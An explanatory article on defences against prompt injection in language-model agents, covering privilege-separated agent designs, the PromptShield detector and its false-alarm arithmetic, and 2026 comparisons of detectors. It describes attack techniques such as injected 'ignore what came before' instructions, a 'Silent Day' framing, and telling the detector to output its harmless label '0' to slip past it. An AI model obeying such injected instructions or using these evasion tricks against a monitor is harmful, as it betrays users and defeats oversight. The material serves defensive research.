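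Jacob and colleagues started from a 2023 design by the programmer Simon Willison, in which the first model stores its results in sealed variables. The second model can pass a sealed variable along but cannot read it. This is safe but very restrictive, because an agent cannot fix a bug without any information about the bug report. Jacob and colleagues therefore let the second model read the few types of data that cannot carry a command.

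Their shopping agent shows how much information can pass between two models under such tight limits. The first model reads each customer review and gives it two whole-number scores, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The second model receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews. A hostile review can get any score, but it cannot move the median far unless most of the other reviews are hostile too. Attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded 31.7% of the time.

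The calendar agent passes on proposed meeting times as choices from a list of time slots. The meeting's description stays in a sealed variable and goes into the calendar entry unread. Without the defence, 63% of attacks got the agent to leak the user's calendar.

The bug-fixing agent receives even less. It gets a file number and the numbers of the lines where the bug seems to be, and has to work out the rest from the code. In this first version of the paper, the defence cut the share of bugs fixed from 49.7% to 14.6%, a relative drop of about 70%. In the revised version the drop was about a third, but the undefended agent had also improved, so the two experiments differ in more than the defence.

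Unlike Jatmo's near-zero rate, the defended agents' attack success rate of zero follows from their design and does not depend on which attacks the team tried. An attacker can still make the first model send the wrong line number, and the second model may then work needlessly on code that has no bug.

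## PromptShield: detecting prompt injection with few false alarms

Jatmo and StruQ change the model that responds to requests, whereas PromptShield leaves it unchanged and adds a second model that first checks each request for prompt injection. Requests it classifies as harmless go through unchanged, and the rest get a refusal. Jacob and colleagues released PromptShield in January 2025 and presented it that year at CODASPY, a conference on data security. The name refers to both a benchmark, a fixed collection of harmless requests and attacks, and a detector trained on part of it.

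A detector suits developers who use a proprietary model and cannot retrain it. However, it can miss attacks or flag harmless inputs. Earlier detectors were mostly designed to catch more attacks, but Jacob and colleagues concentrated on reducing false alarms.

### Why a 1% false alarm rate is high

The true positive rate is the share of real attacks that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. The detector gives each input a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which an input counts as an attack. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

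On its own benchmark, PromptShield catches 94.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. If a service received a million requests and 1,000 of them were attacks, PromptShield would flag 948 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests at those rates, so only about 9% of its alerts would be real. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it catches 65.3% of attacks, which would give 653 real alerts and 999 false ones. This stricter setting would miss 295 more attacks but flag almost 9,000 fewer harmless requests.

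If π is the share of requests that are attacks, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

When attacks are rare, the share of alerts that are real depends far more on the false positive rate, F, than on the detection rate, T. Even if a detector caught all 1,000 attacks, only about 9% of its alerts would be real if F stayed at 1%. This result depends heavily on how common attacks are, and one in a thousand is only an illustration. With one attack in a hundred, about half the alerts at the 1% setting would be real.

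### Conversations and applications

An application's developer can run a detector on that application's requests alone, but a model provider such as OpenAI would have to run it on all requests, including ordinary chatbot conversations. These conversations contain no application instructions to override, and users have little reason to attack themselves. Jacob and colleagues therefore treat every conversational request as free of prompt injection and count any alert on one as a false alarm.

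The PromptShield benchmark uses public datasets, with different sources for training and evaluation. The training data includes conversations from Ultrachat and tasks from Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions. The evaluation data includes people's conversations with online chatbots from LMSYS, longer tasks written by human experts, and some Python programming problems.

Most of the attacks are harmless tasks with an extra instruction in the data. Some only add the instruction, others first tell the model to ignore what came before or supply a fake answer to the original task, and some combine these tricks. The training part also includes entries from HackAPrompt, the competition that supplied attacks for the Jatmo tests. Ten linking phrases introduce the injected instructions in training, and eleven different ones in evaluation. One evaluation phrase announces a "Silent Day" on which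 the model may send text messages but not print anything.

This separation makes it harder for a detector to score well by memorising phrases. But the same basic tricks appear in both parts, so the evaluation tests new wording and subjects more than new kinds of attack. The LMSYS conversations are also cleaner than real traffic, because the team used OpenAI's moderation tool to remove anything with a slight sign of toxicity. That kept jailbreaks from being confused with injections, but it means the evaluation doesn't show how often PromptShield would flag the jailbreaks and abuse that a provider receives.

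The detector's training set contained 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks. Its main version is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). It outputs 1 for an injection and 0 for a harmless request.

An ordinary classifier picks the more probable label, which treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. Jacob and colleagues instead set a target false positive rate. They scored the evaluation examples, calculated the detection and false positive rates at many thresholds, and chose a threshold that came close to the target. They did the same for rival detectors so that a badly chosen default threshold would not put those detectors at a disadvantage.

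### Results

The table shows the share of attacks caught at two false positive rates. The names in brackets are the models the team fine-tuned to make each version of PromptShield.

| Detector | Parameters | Area under the curve | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 279 million | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 184 million | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Fmops | 67 million | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% |
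| ProtectAI v2 | 184 million | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptShield (FLAN-T5-small) | 61 million | 0.942 | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| PromptShield (DeBERTa) | 184 million | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield (FLAN-T5-base) | 223 million | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| PromptShield (FLAN-T5-large) | 751 million | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| PromptShield (Llama 3.2) | 1 billion | 0.960 | 67.3% | 30.8% |
| PromptShield (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

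At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the main version of PromptShield caught 65.3% of attacks, while PromptGuard, the best rival at that setting, caught 9.4%. At a rate of 1%, PromptGuard caught 12.8%, far below the 71% Meta had reported. Different definitions may explain part of that gap. PromptGuard has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, and it labelled even "hello!" an injection. After consulting its developers, Jacob and colleagues counted its "jailbreak" label instead. PromptShield also had the advantage of being trained on attacks built much like those in the evaluation.

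The largest model did much better than the others, but size alone does not explain the results. FLAN-T5-base beat two larger models at the 1% setting. The DeBERTa version has the same base model as InjecGuard but caught nearly five times as many attacks at the 0.1% setting, which suggests that the difference comes from the training data. More training examples also helped, mostly up to 5,000. At the 0.1% setting, the 8-billion-parameter model caught 28.1% of attacks after training on 1,000 examples, 60.1% after 5,000 and 65.3% after 20,000.

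Researchers often measure a detector by its area under the curve, the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless input. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The measure covers every threshold, including many that would flag half of all harmless traffic, so it can be a poor guide to performance at the few thresholds an operator would accept. FLAN-T5-small has a higher area than PromptGuard but catches fewer attacks at both settings in the table. Increasing the training examples from 1,000 to 20,000 raised the area only from 0.981 to 0.998, but more than doubled the share of attacks caught at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

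Jacob and colleagues also trained a version of the detector without conversations in its training data. With both versions set to a false positive rate of 0.05% on application data, the version trained without conversations flagged 0.32% of harmless conversations, compared with 0.06% for the full version. But it caught 70.9% of attacks on applications, compared with 53.7% for the full version. A model provider would want the full version, while a developer protecting a single application would do better with the one trained without conversations.

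### Limits of the tests

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that they should not have set the thresholds on the evaluation data, and they recommend using separate validation data. An operator must choose a threshold before seeing the traffic, so the actual false positive rate may be higher or lower than planned. The strictest settings also depend on very few cases. The evaluation set has about 24,000 examples, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means at most 24 false alarms, and a few unusual requests could shift the threshold.

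The team tested some hand-written injections with an extra instruction aimed at the detector, but not attacks optimised to get past it. Telling the detector to print "Not injected!" never worked, but telling it to print "0", its own code for a harmless request, worked 11.4% of the time. To succeed, an injection that gets past the detector must also work on the main model.

All the training data is in English, and the benchmark leaves out images, multi-turn conversations and requests that involve tools. The lack of tool requests has become a serious gap because later work on detection is largely about agents, which constantly read text from their tools.

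### Detectors in 2026

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen released detectors on text of this kind, but did not include PromptShield. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, once with clean data and once with injections planted in the data. Any tool output that differed between the two runs had to contain an injection. A third test used BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. The table shows the share of injections that some of the detectors caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

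| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor (2026) | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PromptGuard (2024) | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

Meta's second version is much better than its first on agent tasks, but a detector's good result on one test did not reliably predict its result on another. PIGuard led on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, but it detected almost no attacks on AgentDojo at this setting. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged a harmless message confirming a password change, and its false alarms would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks. Horizon-Labs had trained on text resembling tool outputs, and Liu found no overlap between its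 training data and the tests.

Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training data in form. PromptShield was never trained on tool outputs, so if Liu is right, its benchmark scores are weak evidence of how it would perform inside an agent.

Some newer detectors read a language model's internal state instead of training a whole model to classify text. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on the numbers that Llama 3.1 computes at the last word of the data. In their tests, it flagged 0.5% of harmless inputs and missed 1.4% of attacks. PIGuard flagged a similar share of harmless inputs but missed 70.2% of attacks. PromptGuard missed 8.7% of attacks but flagged 40.3% of harmless inputs. They did not compare PIShield with PromptShield. In the example of a million requests, PIShield's rates would give 986 real alerts and 4,995 false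 ones.

Published results still vary widely from test to test. *BASIS* (2026) reports almost perfect detection and describes the problem as saturated in its own setting. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) pooled several benchmarks and found that no method caught more than 12.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, too few to justify automatic blocking. Attacks made up 88.2% of that pool, so it does not resemble normal traffic. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), ProtectAI's second detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

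Harmless text about security is especially hard for detectors to classify. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real. It still flagged about a third of the harmless prompts about security in one test set. They chose those prompts to provoke mistakes, so the figure does not estimate the false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic. Changing the detector's threshold did not solve the problem, and adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data helped mainly with prompts similar to the added ones.

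In tests on web pages, *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that a specialised detector with only 0.8 billion parameters had a higher F1 score than every general-purpose model it tested. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rate of the leading models but still flagged 3.8% to 4.8% of harmless pages. Recognising an attack did not ensure that a model would resist it. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had identified it as an attack in a separate test.

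Most of these tests use fixed attacks, and an attacker who knows the detector can do better. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested a detector from an unrelated project, prompt-shield, that compares text with known attacks. It caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks but none of 20 adapted to evade it. Combining detectors can help. In another small test, the project's full set of detectors caught all 20 attacks that had evaded one of them. Liu recommends using detectors as one filter alongside restrictions on what an agent can do, which is the approach of Alomair's later work on privilege separation.

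### Related work on code and jailbreaks

Alomair also co-wrote *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), on detecting security flaws in source code, which are also rare. The paper lists him at both KACST and the University of Washington, which supports the newspaper's account of a continuing affiliation with the university. The team found that older datasets often labelled harmless code as vulnerable and had copies of the same code in training and test data. Their replacement, PrimeVul, has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones. It puts the oldest code in the training set and the newest in the test set, so that models are not trained on code newer than the code they are tested on. StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, had an F1 score of 68.26% on an older dataset, but the same trained model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul. Training on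 PrimeVul raised this to 18.05%, but the model still missed about 90% of flaws when the team limited false alarms to 0.5% of harmless functions. The team also showed GPT-4 pairs of functions from before and after a security fix. It judged both functions correctly in 12.9% of pairs, against 22.7% for random guessing. These results are for models available by early 2024, but the benchmark is still used, for example in *SecCodePRM* (2026).

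PromptShield also does not adapt to new attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime*, which Alomair co-wrote, addresses this limit by retraining a jailbreak detector every week. Piet and colleagues found that retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as retraining on human labels when the detector started with a month of human-labelled data, but not when it started with a week. The method depends on attacks changing slowly, which may be more likely in this dataset because the team simulated about three quarters of the jailbreaks by sampling 76 templates according to their popularity on a website. For entirely new attacks, they built a second system that looks for prompts that have drawn a harmful reply. It replaces the harmful request with ten others, one at a time, and counts the prompt as a jailbreak if the replies cover at least five kinds of harm. Against AutoDAN and GCG, two automated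 attack methods absent from the dataset, it caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. The second system was less accurate than the retrained detector on the dataset itself, and Piet and colleagues suggest using it to bring possible new attacks to human analysts.
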